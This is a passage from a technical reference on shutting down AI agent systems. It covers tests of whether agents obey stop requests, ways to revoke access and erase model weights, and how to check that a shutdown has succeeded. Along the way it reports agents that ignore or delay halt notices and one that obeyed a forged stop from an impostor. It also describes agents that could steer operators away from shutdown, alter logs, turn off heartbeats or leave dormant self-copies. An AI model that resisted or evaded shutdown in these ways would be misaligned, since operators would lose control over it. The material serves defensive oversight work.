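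Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but an agent that also takes orders by email needs proof of identity that works on every channel. The attack was a single demonstration by researchers who were trying to break the agents, so it can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

Forged stop requests can also help defenders, such as a website owner who wants to halt somebody else's malicious agent. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park tested stop messages hidden in web pages. The messages' effect depended heavily on the model, and none stopped malicious agents without also stopping harmless ones.

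### Interrupting live agents

ShutdownMod's agents never did anything after the request arrived, because the software blocked their commands. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, interrupted agents that were carrying out real work. Each agent logged in to a server to check the server's disk, memory and processor load. After the agent's first or second command, a halt notice appeared either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

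GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, never stopped in 40 trials. They didn't mention any of the 20 notices that appeared in the command output. They acknowledged all 20 that appeared in the conversation, but typically finished the check before reporting that somebody had asked them to halt. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the notice in the command output, so the result depends on the model here too.

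The low scores depend partly on how a test defines failure. Munirathinam fails an agent for ignoring a halt notice in a command's output, while Biyani and colleagues fail an agent for obeying a stop request in a file, although both messages are text in the data the agent reads. Before a company can score such a test, it has to decide whether a server's owner may give orders to an agent that somebody else runs.

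Munirathinam also compared asking agents to stop with enforcing the stop. In a simulated task with six models, the agents stopped on request in 28 of 120 trials. When the harness checked for the notice and ended the run itself, all 120 runs stopped. This result is almost guaranteed by design, but it confirms that the mechanism worked with all six models. The harness also never stopped a run in the 60 trials that had no notice.

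Stopping may be easier for an agent than changing course. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during long web tasks to revise or withdraw instructions, and found that even powerful models struggled to adapt.

### What zero failures can prove

Grok 4.6 stopped in all 300 of its SWE-bench trials without the signature check. That doesn't mean it always stops. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time is

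*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If a model stops when told to in all 300 trials, a company can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 70,000 | 0.004% |

Even this claim may be too strong. Grok's 300 trials came from 50 tasks with six requests each. If its behaviour depends mainly on the task, the 300 trials provide little more information than 50 independent ones would, and the limit is closer to 5.8 percent. The limit also applies only to the situation tested. In the matching Terminal-Bench runs, Grok failed 7.3 percent of the time.

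A 1 percent failure rate is high for a company with many agents. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents when they broke into Hugging Face, and at that rate about 12 would ignore a request to stop. For a 95 percent chance that all 1,200 obey, the failure rate would have to be below about 0.004 percent. Showing this would take about 70,000 trials without a failure, more than the whole ShutdownMod study ran. These figures also assume that agents fail independently, which may not be true of agents that communicate with one another. Testing can't realistically provide that assurance, so a company with many agents needs stop channels that work without the agents' cooperation.

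### How far the results apply to a real shutdown

ShutdownMod measures one or two replies to a shutdown request that has already arrived. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would score as fully compliant if it had persuaded its operator never to send such a request. The documentation agent from the start of this reference would also get that score if it replied that it was stopping, even if its nightly task remained on the schedule.

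A model's apparently sincere statement that it has stopped can also be false. In another conversation, the agent that obeyed the Discord impostor had announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. Each time, it answered the next message because it had no way to stop itself.

All the tasks involved programming, and the agents' goals came from their instructions. A model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might behave differently, particularly if it recognised that it was being tested. Outside judges often recognised the tests as tests.

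For an irreversible shutdown, the biggest gap is that agents were told only to stop, and never that the model's weights would be erased. The threat of erasure, like the promise of storage, should matter mainly to an agent that acts to preserve itself. The reasons agents gave in ShutdownMod mostly concern the task or the sender, which suggests that the threat would have little added effect. This evidence is weak, because nobody gave these models a reason to mention survival.

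A company could test whether a model stops when told to by falsely announcing its deletion, but later models might learn from the published results that such announcements are untrue. The company could avoid lying by using a small research model and then deleting it, although a small model may not behave like a large one.

### What to test before deployment

A company can close some of these gaps by testing the system it is about to deploy, in a sealed copy of its normal surroundings with the same harness and tools. The test should include:

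- **Live work.** Let the agent's commands run inside the copy, and check from outside whether its processes and scheduled tasks have ended.
- **The real notice.** Use the exact wording and signature that the operators would use in an emergency, along with several other versions, at early, middle and late points in long tasks.
- **Forgeries.** Send requests with a missing signature, a false one, and a genuine one copied from another task. The agent should carry on working after all three.
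- **Runs without a request.** These show how often the agent stops by itself, and they can expose scoring errors. Munirathinam discovered one this way, when a keyword meant to detect that an agent had noticed the halt also matched the name of the test account.
- **A chance to interfere beforehand.** Give the agent some influence over whether the request is sent, and record whether it uses it.
- **Complete counts.** Report refusals, delays, silent continuations and garbled replies separately, with the number of different tasks as well as the number of trials.
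- **A system that never complies.** Replace the model with a simple program that ignores every request, and confirm that the operators can still stop it.

The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the harness or the wording of the notice. A failure on the last item should block deployment, however well the model scored on the others.

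## Carrying out the shutdown in phases

Operators can shut an AI system down through the harness, the network and the servers, without the model's agreement. The order of the steps affects how long parts of the system can keep acting and how much evidence survives. A planned shutdown has eight phases.

| Phase | What the operators do | What must be true before they go on | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
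| Refuse new work | Close the queue and block new agents and schedules | The number of open tasks has stopped rising | Yes |
| Hand over | Move dependent services to a fallback | Each service has run on its fallback with real users | Yes, while the old system runs |
| Revoke access | Close the network gateway, stop issuing tokens and tell other services to reject old ones | Test requests with old tokens fail, or the operators know when the tokens expire | Yes, except for requests that a service has already accepted |
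| Cancel other work | Disable schedules and triggers, then end delegated programs | Every item in the inventory has ended or is on a list of unknowns | Schedules yes, half-finished jobs perhaps not |
| End the instances | Force every process to stop | The count is zero and stays there | They can start new instances, but unsaved state is gone |
| Copy the evidence | Copy logs, notes and disks to storage the system could never reach | Someone has opened the copies and compared them with the originals | Nothing to undo |
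| Hold | Keep the weights offline while investigators work | Two people have signed the order to destroy | Yes |
| Destroy | Erase every known copy of the weights | | No |

The system first stops accepting new work so that the inventory doesn't grow while the operators work through it. The operators then hand services over to their fallbacks while the old system is still running, so that a service can switch back if its fallback fails. They leave the main copying until the instances have ended and no agent can alter the files.

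Ending an instance erases its working memory. Losing the model's part of that memory matters little, because investigators can recalculate nearly everything the model did from its weights and the harness's log. Programs in the agent's sandbox may leave no such log, so the operators should freeze each sandbox and save an image of its memory and disk before ending it.

Cleaning up can also destroy evidence. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating harmful material and recording its origins and descendants before deleting any of it. An operator who finds a suspicious nightly job should therefore disable it but keep its instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents' identities, which can be registered, active, suspended or retired. Suspending an agent withdraws its access but keeps the record of that access.

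### Cutting access before ending the instances

An agent's actions can take effect after the agent has been shut down, so it may not be best to end the agents first, even though they are what the operators want to stop.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls of six open-source frameworks for building harnesses. The test programs contained no model and logged when each action took effect. None of the six frameworks had controls that did everything their names implied. In some cases a tool completed its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. In the five frameworks with an approval step, an action running in parallel went ahead while the run waited for a person's decision. With live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not happen in a benchmark of more ordinary work, where the models made their changes one at a time.

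Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the framework, which closes when an operator cancels the run. It blocked every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. The gate can't stop actions that bypass it, so the operators also have to close the network routes around it.

Some actions have already passed the gate. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that has put a message in a remote queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operators cancel the task, revoke the agent's token and confirm that its process has exited, but a remote worker can still read the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

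Zhu and Wang therefore require a "fence" at every service that can carry out an action. From a recorded moment on, the service refuses any request that depends on the old authority, no matter when the agent sent it. In their tests, a late action succeeded in all three runs that used only cancellation or only a central revocation, and failed in all four runs with fences, including one where the system restarted. These seven runs used their own software, so they show that the idea can work, but not how often outside services would support it.

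A fence can't reverse a request that a service accepted earlier. If an agent's purchase times out, nobody on the agent's side knows whether it went through, so the operators have to ask the seller. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking the agent's access prevents a second attempt but leaves the first one unresolved.

### Counting the minutes

Suppose a hospital group runs 1,000 agents. Two services, appointment booking and medicine ordering, depend on them. Fifty scheduled jobs each start a new agent once an hour, at evenly spaced times. Access tokens are valid for 60 minutes, and some agents have passed theirs to programs on outside servers. The services that receive a token check its signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so they accept it until it expires.

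The operators need 20 minutes to move the two services to a fallback, 1 minute to close the gateway and stop issuing tokens, 10 minutes to disable the jobs, and 5 minutes to save and end the instances.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The operators close the queue and begin the handover |
| 09:20 | Both services are running on their fallbacks |
| 09:21 | The gateway is closed and the issuer has stopped issuing tokens |
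| 09:31 | All 50 jobs are disabled |
| 09:36 | All 1,000 instances have ended; copying begins |
| 10:21 | The last old token expires |
| 13:00 | The copies are complete and the weights are offline |
| Day 90 | The hold ends |

A second team also completes the handover by 09:20, but then ends the instances, disables the jobs and revokes access, in that order. The table shows the number of minutes after 09:20 during which something can still affect the outside world.

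| What can still act | Instances first | Access first | Access first, with every token checked with the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 agents | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Agents started by scheduled jobs | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside programs with a copied token | 76 | 61 | 1 |

The team that stops the instances first sees the instance count reach zero at 09:25. While the team spends the next ten minutes disabling the jobs, about four jobs start new agents (50 jobs × 10/60 of an hour, halved because the number of active jobs is falling). These agents receive new tokens and can work until the gateway closes at 09:36. A token issued just before the gateway closes is valid until 10:36.

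If the operators revoke access first, the agents keep running for up to 15 more minutes but can change only their own sandboxes. The operators can use that time to give notice and ask each agent what it has delegated. The answers may be false, but they can point to jobs missing from the inventory.

Changing the order saves only 15 of the 76 minutes, because the outside programs still have their tokens. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls it a largely unsolved problem to revoke tokens that agents have passed down a chain and that services check offline. The hospital has several ways to reduce the delay, all of which have a cost:

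- Services can check each token with the issuer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the extra delay acceptable in most cases. If services also check the token from which each token derives, the operators can revoke an agent and everything below it together, but the check takes longer with every level.
- Tokens can expire after 5 minutes. The outside programs then stop by 09:26, but the issuer has to handle 200 renewals a minute instead of 17, and a five-minute fault there would stop every agent.
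- Tokens can allow a fixed number of requests. A program that makes 10 requests a second can make 36,000 in an hour, but with a limit of 200 it has to stop after 20 seconds.

The hospital may also have to pay for what the outside programs do. Suppose one of them orders medicines from a wholesaler at ten o'clock. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority but not its apparent authority. A company that has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard of the revocation. An English court applied this rule in *Drew v Nunn* (1879), holding a man bound to a trader who didn't know that the man's insanity had ended his agent's authority. The hospital should therefore notify its suppliers when it revokes access.

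### When stopping one agent starts another

The scheduled jobs are only one way activity can resume after a stop. Software that keeps a service running may replace an agent that disappears. A queue may give the unfinished task to another agent, which repeats a purchase the original had already made. Agents waiting for the original's result may delegate the work again. In Lu's example, a program starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops.

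Lu recommends disabling any task of that last kind before stopping the agent. If the operators don't know about the task, revoking access first still helps, because the new task can do little if it depends on the same gateway and tokens. The task remains dangerous if the agent gave it a separate account.

Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an agent in charge of others shut them down when it is shut down itself. To limit the damage if this fails, it also recommends giving agents fixed lifetimes, after which they shut down automatically, and capping the number of agents and the resources they use.

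Passing the signal from agent to agent is unreliable in a deep hierarchy. If 99 percent of agents pass it on at each of four levels, about 96 percent of those at the bottom receive it. If the bottom level has 1,000 agents, about 39 would keep running. An agent that the operators terminate by force also can't pass the signal on. The harness should therefore send the stop signal directly to every agent in its records and use signaling between agents as a backup.

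A fixed lifetime stops agents that the records omit, but only if each sub-agent's limit expires no later than its parent's. Otherwise, an agent with a two-hour limit could start a successor in its last minute, the successor would get its own two hours and could do the same, and the work might never end.

The cap must fall as the shutdown proceeds. If it stays at 1,000 and the hosting software replaces agents as fast as the operators end them, the number of agents never drops. Blocking new agents in the first phase prevents this, provided the block also covers replacements for failed agents.

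*VERA* (2026), a design for withdrawing a single delegation, warns that ending everything below an agent can cut off a shared agent that somebody else has also authorised. But ending only the agents that one organisation deployed can miss sub-agents in another organisation's systems. Suppose the hospital's agents share a translation agent with the billing department. If it runs on the model that the hospital wants to destroy, it has to end, and billing needs a fallback too. If it runs on another model, it can stay, but Zhu and Wang would first require a new authorisation based entirely on billing's permission, so that it can't keep using the retired system's authority.

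### When speed matters more than a clean handover

Under the planned order, 1,000 agents keep full access for 20 more minutes while the two services move to their fallbacks. In an emergency, the operators can revoke access immediately, but the services will then have no support until the fallbacks are ready.

Suppose the outage would cost the hospital $5,000 a minute, and agents that were out of control would do $1 million of damage a minute. If *p* is the chance that they are out of control, then:

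- handing over first costs 20 × *p* × $1 million in expected damage;
- revoking first costs 20 × $5,000 = $100,000.

Handing over first is better only if *p* is below $5,000 / $1 million, or 0.5 percent. The 20 minutes cancel out, so a faster handover reduces the loss either way but doesn't change which order is better. With these figures, a 0.9 percent chance that an alarm is real, as in the earlier monitoring example, would justify cutting access first. If the outage could kill patients, the loss from it is far higher, so the threshold rises and the hospital needs a fallback that can take over in seconds.

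The hospital could also take a middle course and revoke all of the agent's permissions except those to write to the appointment calendar and to place small orders with one wholesaler. This resembles the graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act, but it is safe only if the danger lies outside the remaining permissions. *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*, the US standards institute's report on a May 2026 meeting, identifies containment based on an agent's permissions as an area that needs more attention ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the reason: an agent may use many connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop it.

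People may have no time to work out such a compromise during the emergency. Participants at the NIST meeting warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The operators should therefore prepare both orders as scripts and rehearse them, so that the person on call only has to choose one. Sienicki and Sienicki note that operators can order a precautionary shutdown in response to warning signs, before anyone understands the underlying problem. Lu similarly advises making an urgent stop first and checking afterward what is still running.

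### What the operators see when a phase fails

Many failures look like success on the operators' own screen.

| Phase | How it can fail | What the operators see |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new work | Agents create tasks for one another | The queue is closed, but the number of open tasks keeps rising |
| Hand over | The fallback still relies on the old system for one step | The fallback passes its test, then fails when access closes |
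| Revoke access | A service has stored the old token | The issuer's page reads "revoked", while the service's log shows new requests |
| Cancel other work | Nobody recorded one of the jobs | Every listed job is disabled, then an unexpected agent starts |
| End the instances | Hosting software replaces them | The count falls and climbs again |
| Copy the evidence | A log has gaps, or an agent has altered it | The copy finishes without an error; the gaps appear only in a comparison with the gateway's records |
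| Hold | Someone copies or starts the weights | Nothing, unless the store records every access |
| Destroy | Someone has forgotten a copy | Every listed copy shows as erased |

In several rows, the useful evidence comes from somewhere other than where the command was carried out, such as the service that receives a token instead of the issuer that revoked it. The operators need access to those outside logs before the emergency, which in the hospital's case may require a clause in the wholesaler's contract.

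The display can also distinguish what the operators know from what they have only requested. Zhu and Wang's procedure returns one of three results: the old authority can no longer cause anything new, something can still act, or the evidence is insufficient. If a service doesn't answer, the result remains "insufficient", however long the operators wait. For the hospital's jobs, "47 disabled, 1 running, 2 unknown" is much more useful than "50 cancellation requests sent". Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the two unknown jobs count as unsafe.

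### The people and services that relied on the system

A fallback can work and still be too small. If the agents book 6,000 appointments a day and each clerk can book 60, a hospital that has kept 20 clerks can handle 1,200, or a fifth of the demand. It has to decide beforehand which patients come first, or pay for more staff or a simpler booking program. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. They recommend independent fallbacks, rehearsed transitions and staff who retain their skills.

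In *AI Debris*, Frimpong extends these duties beyond shutdown. He proposes a 13-step decommissioning protocol and specifies the evidence an auditor should find for each step. The steps correspond roughly to the phases above, as follows.

| When | Steps in the protocol | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shutdown | Define what triggers the withdrawal | A signed authorisation |
| While copying the evidence | Freeze the record of the system's decisions; document what it was for and how people used it | Archived outputs, a timeline from decisions to actions, a list of users |
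| During the hold | Review incidents and near misses; check data, working routines, staff skills, public trust and exclusion | A comparison of procedures before and after the AI, a training assessment, complaints |
| From the hold onwards | Provide redress, name a responsible officer, correct the damage, inform the public and archive the lessons | An appeals channel with deadlines, the officer's name, a register of corrections |

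Suppose the booking agents gave every patient a priority score. After the shutdown, the scores are still in the patients' files, and clerks may continue to sort by them, in which case the hospital would still be following the system's judgments. To check for this, Frimpong asks whether current records still contain classifications that the withdrawn system produced. He also asks whether staff could competently do the old task today without the system, and whether the institution can name the person responsible for repairing the harm.

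The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how long these duties can last. Frimpong reports that the authorities removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases as an indirect result of the families' financial and administrative troubles. Ending the algorithm did not settle the victims' claims. The government resigned in January 2021, and official reports from that year said that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress.

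Redress also affects when to destroy the model. Frimpong's frozen decision record includes outputs, logs and data snapshots, but not weights. These can show what score a patient received, but an investigator may need to run the model again to find out why. The hospital should therefore invite complaints as soon as the hold begins and test the disputed cases before it ends. A patient who complains two years later will have to rely on the archived records.

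The protocol is weak because it relies on an organisation to produce evidence against itself. Frimpong concedes that few would do this voluntarily, since an honest company would bear costs that its competitors avoid. He suggests that regulators or large customers should require it, and that the law should protect people who report failures in good faith, as it does in aviation. His cases illustrate the problem but don't test the protocol, so nobody yet knows whether 13 steps of documentation would have helped the Dutch families sooner.

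### The hold and the point of no return

US agencies recommend a step similar to the hold. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and testing. According to the Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise developers to preserve the weights and the surrounding environments as far as an investigation needs them. Before restarting any agents, developers should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.

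These checks are also necessary if investigators run the model during the hold, because running it is a restart, even on an isolated machine. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) adds that the agencies want developers to expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently, and to map the ways an agent could relaunch itself or regain access. Under the practices, the company's leadership decides whether to resume, and it has a financial reason to restart the model.

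The shutdown becomes irreversible when the operators erase the last readable copy of the weights, because until then they can restart the system. Some events in earlier phases also can't be undone, such as an order that the wholesaler has already shipped. Erasing surplus copies during the hold leaves fewer for a thief to find, and the operators can still restart the system from a copy they keep.

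Two people from separate organisations should sign before the operators cross it. Their statement should cover:

- the finding of investigators with no stake in the model, who have either confirmed the danger or been unable to clear it by the end of the hold;
- written confirmation that no court, agency or law requires the weights;
- the inventory, including any item whose state is still unknown;
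- the evidence, which someone other than the operators has opened and read;
- the dependent services, any disputed decisions that investigators still need to test, and the name of the officer responsible for them.

The destruction stops if the alarm is found to have been false or if the law requires the weights to be preserved. Other gaps in the statement don't stop it, because otherwise the owner could keep a dangerous model indefinitely by leaving an item unfinished. The signatories should receive a draft by day 75, which leaves two weeks to test the remaining cases or replace an unreadable copy of a log. If something is still missing on day 90, they sign anyway and record what is missing and who will pursue it.

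The signatures only arm the procedure, as with a rocket's destruct system. The operators then wait 24 hours, during which either signatory can withdraw if a court order arrives or new evidence clears the model. After that, a separate command starts the erasure.

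## Erasing the weights and checking that the system has ended

Erasure has to make every copy of the weights unreadable, including those on worn-out drives and backup tapes. Ordinary deletion usually removes only a file's entry in the drive's index and leaves the contents in place until new data overwrites them. Operators also have to confirm before the erasure that no instance is still running, because whoever controls the machine it runs on could save the weights again from memory.

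### Ways to erase a drive

The main US guide is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), revised for the second time that September. It counts data as erased when recovering it is infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover it. In the July draft of the revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) distinguish three grades of erasure. Clearing protects against someone who reads the drive through its normal connection. Purging and destroying also protect against a state-of-the-art laboratory. Clearing isn't enough for weights that cost a billion dollars to produce or that could help someone kill people, because recovering them would justify a laboratory's effort.

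| Method | Grade | What it leaves behind | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting with ordinary write commands | Clear | A working drive, perhaps with old data in areas the user can't reach | The drive is damaged or has hidden spare space |
| The drive's own erase command | Purge | A drive that someone may be able to reuse | The manufacturer implemented the command badly |
| Destroying the encryption key | Purge | A complete but encrypted copy | Another copy of the key survives |
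| Melting, burning or disintegrating the drive | Destroy | Ash or small particles | The pieces are too large |

Overwriting can miss data in parts of a drive that the user can't address. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive that holds 1,024 GB but lets its user address only 900 GB. The drive uses the rest as spare space and may move data into it. The hidden 124 GB could hold all the weights of a 60-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, though it is more likely to hold scattered fragments. Repeating the overwriting doesn't help, because every pass misses the same areas. Some people used to make as many as 39 passes, which Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against.

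Physical methods can also fail to destroy all the data. A bullet hole leaves parts of a drive readable, and the draft recommends shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data, because modern drives store so much in a small area. Degaussing, which wipes a magnetic disk with a strong magnetic field, may ruin a flash drive without erasing its data.

A company that rents cloud storage can't physically access the drives, so destroying the encryption key may be its only option. The final edition leaves most technical details to other standards, but NIST says it expands the guidance on this method.

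### Destroying the key

If a company has encrypted the weights, it can erase the short decryption key instead of overwriting the large file. Erasing the key takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting a 20-terabyte drive at 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours. Erasing the key also makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, including forgotten copies.

A company that wants to erase a model's weights by destroying their encryption key has to plan for this before it trains the model. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on this method if anyone stored the data on the drive before turning encryption on, because the unencrypted version may still be there. Each model should also have its own key, so that the company can destroy one model without losing the others.

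Suppose each attempt to erase a copy of the weights or a key works 99 percent of the time, and failures are independent. If a company has 20 unencrypted copies of the weights, the chance of erasing them all is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. If all 20 are encrypted with one key stored on three devices, the chance of erasing the key from all three is 0.99³, or 97 percent.

The company can do better by splitting the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, and keeping each share in a separate device. The key then survives only if at least two erasures fail, so the chance of destroying it is 99.97 percent. The company can also lose one share by accident during the 90-day hold and still rebuild the key. But whenever investigators combine the shares to run the model, the machine they use holds the whole key and needs erasing too.

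These figures assume that no unencrypted copy survives. Ordinary chips can't calculate with encrypted weights, so unencrypted ones exist wherever the model has run, and often in other places as well:

- the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that each chip holds only a part of the weights, so a large model is spread over many of them;
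- the main memory of the servers, and caches on their local drives that let the model restart quickly;
- checkpoints from training, and compressed or fine-tuned versions;
- backups that somebody made before the company started encrypting;
- crash reports and evidence, since an image of a server's memory may include the weights.

Oversight can add to the list of copies the company must destroy. One proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is for chips to occasionally record the contents of their memory. A short fingerprint of the weights is harmless, but sending the full contents to outside storage creates more copies.

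*Can't we just unplug it?* treats finding the redundant parts of a system and disabling them as separate problems, and finding them is usually harder here. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the inventory omits a copy, and half of such copies are encrypted. If erasing the known copies one by one has an 82 percent chance of working, the chance that no usable copy remains is 0.82 × 0.90, or 74 percent. If all the known copies are encrypted and destroying the key has a 97 percent chance of working, that chance rises to 0.97 × 0.95, or 92 percent. The company would gain more from searching better for unencrypted copies than from erasing the key more reliably.

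### What a device can prove about its own memory

Hao, Clarke and Zorzo (2014), in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability*, point out that deletion software normally returns one bit of information, "success" or "failure". The user can't easily check this answer, so they have to trust it.

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) presents a way for a small device to prove that it has erased its memory, even if malware controls the device.

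1. A trusted computer, the verifier, sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold.
2. The device stores them, which overwrites everything else.
3. The device sends them all back.

Random bits can't be compressed, so a device that secretly keeps 100 bits of its old contents has no room for 100 of the new random bits. It has to guess them, with a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of getting them all right.

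Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device reply with a short code calculated from the random data. If the code were an ordinary hash, the device could calculate it as the data arrived, without storing it. Their code depends on a key that arrives last, so the device has to store the rest of the data before it can start the calculation.

On a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about a minute, and calculating the code took 28 seconds with the fastest method. In *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors*, Karame and Li (2015) still found that the process took considerable time and energy. An AI accelerator with 80 GB has over 100,000 times as much memory, but a link that carries 20 GB a second could fill it in four seconds.

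The device can save work by calculating the code from a random sample of its memory. Perito and Tsudik consider a device with 5,120 blocks of memory, 51 of which hold something it should have erased. By their formula, checking 512 blocks has about a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one of the 51 (the paper prints 99.94). Sampling is riskier when checking for malware than for weights, because a tiny program can do harm, while a model missing 99 percent of its weights is useless.

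The proof depends on three assumptions that a data centre can easily violate. The verifier must know exactly how much memory the device has, which is difficult with drives that hide some of their capacity. The hardware must be unmodified, and the device must get no outside help. For example, an accelerator could pass the random data to the server's main memory, keep the weights, and fetch the data back when the verifier asks for it.

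Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming a sensor's radio to cut it off from helpers. Later protocols time each reply so that a device can't get the answer from a distant helper fast enough. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) deals with an attacker on the connection between verifier and device. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for GPUs, the most common type of AI accelerator. A GPU reads its own memory much faster than memory elsewhere, so the time it takes to process some data indicates where the data is. If random data fills the GPU's memory, the weights can't be there too. Monfared and colleagues didn't design the test to check erasure, and they present their measurements as indicators of how a GPU is being used, not as proof.

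Even a perfect proof covers only the memory the verifier tested. Suppose two identical servers have both erased their weights, but the owner of one has a backup in a drawer. Both servers return the same replies to the same random data, so the exchange cannot reveal the backup.

### Published and stolen weights

A company that has published its model's weights can't shut the system down irreversibly. It can end its own instances and withdraw their access, but anyone who downloaded the weights can start new ones.

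Theft is harder to judge because the company may not know whether it happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a computing cluster's real model can be encoded in harmless-looking inputs or outputs, so reading the traffic won't show that the weights stayed inside. The amount of traffic is better evidence. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 GB, a thief could compress them to 250 GB at best, with some loss of quality, and the store sent out only 40 GB before the operators took it offline. Then nobody can have taken a usable copy over that connection, however well they disguised it. Somebody could still have carried out a copy on a drive, and the method doesn't work for servers that routinely send out thousands of gigabytes.

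Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that an AI system that has copied itself might leave dormant copies on many devices, which could restart once people relax the emergency restrictions. He therefore wants the threat eliminated before anyone lifts them, though he reports no case of this happening. The people in charge can't establish that no dormant copy exists, and they can't keep emergency restrictions in place forever. They can lift the restrictions in stages, starting with the ones that do the most damage to everyone else, and watch for renewed activity after each stage.

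### Whether a silent machine has stopped

Operators can query a healthy machine to see which processes it is running. A machine that doesn't respond may have crashed, may be slow, or may be working normally behind a broken network connection. If there is no limit on how long a message can take, nobody can distinguish these cases from the silence alone. For example, a monitor that marks a machine as dead after ten minutes without a message will be wrong about a working machine whose messages take eleven minutes. Waiting forever would avoid this mistake, but the monitor would then never detect a crash.

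Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that, as a consequence, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of computers in such a network will reach agreement if even one of them might crash. Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg showed in 1996 that a group can still reach agreement using monitors that make mistakes, as long as most of the machines keep working and the monitors eventually suspect every crashed machine and stop suspecting at least one working machine. A database can survive the many false suspicions this allows, but in a shutdown, a false suspicion means that the operators count a running agent as ended.

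Many systems have each machine send a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. Heartbeats are much better evidence that something is running than that it has ended, because they can stop for other reasons. Suppose 1,000 instances each send one every 10 seconds, and the network loses 1 in 100 at random. If the monitor declares an instance dead after three missed heartbeats, it makes about nine false declarations a day. If it waits for five, it makes about one every three years, but takes 50 seconds instead of 30 to notice a real failure. Actual networks are less reliable than this, because one broken switch can block heartbeats from hundreds of machines at once. An agent that has gained control of its machine might also turn the heartbeat off.

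Engineers who run clusters of database servers have a practical answer called fencing. If the main server goes silent and a standby takes over too early, both may write to the same data and corrupt it. So before the standby takes over, the cluster software cuts the silent server's power through a separate connection or blocks its access to the shared storage. The engineers don't need to know whether the server was dead, because it can no longer corrupt the data. Zhu and Wang's fences use the same idea to block an agent's old authority.

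For a permanent shutdown, cutting the power is better than cutting the connection, because an isolated instance can keep running. Cutting the power also clears the weights from the accelerators' memory. Memory chips can retain data briefly without power, so the operators should leave the machines off for several minutes and disable any setting that restarts them when the power returns. If the power controller doesn't respond, someone has to unplug the machines by hand. In a rented data centre, that person works for another company, so the contract should provide for this.

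### Measurements from outside

Operators can use a separate electricity meter to check a power controller's report that a machine is off. Suppose a hall has 125 servers, each drawing 3 kilowatts when idle and 10 when running a model. If all the servers are left on, one overlooked instance raises the total from 375 to 382 kilowatts, an increase of about 2 percent that normal variation could hide. If all the other servers are off, the same instance makes the meter read about 10 kilowatts instead of almost zero.

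If the operators have to leave some machines on for other work, they shouldn't rely on those machines' own usage records. Monfared and colleagues warn that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. They instead study sending the GPU a demanding task, such as multiplying large matrices, and timing the answer. A late answer suggests that the chip is also busy with something else, though it doesn't identify the model.

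Network meters outside the machine can reveal an agent that contacts other services, but not one that is working offline. If an offline agent later reconnects, it may try an old credential, so the services that accepted that credential should record every attempt to use it after it is revoked. To do this, they have to keep a list of revoked credentials. If they delete them instead, they can't distinguish an old credential from any other invalid one.

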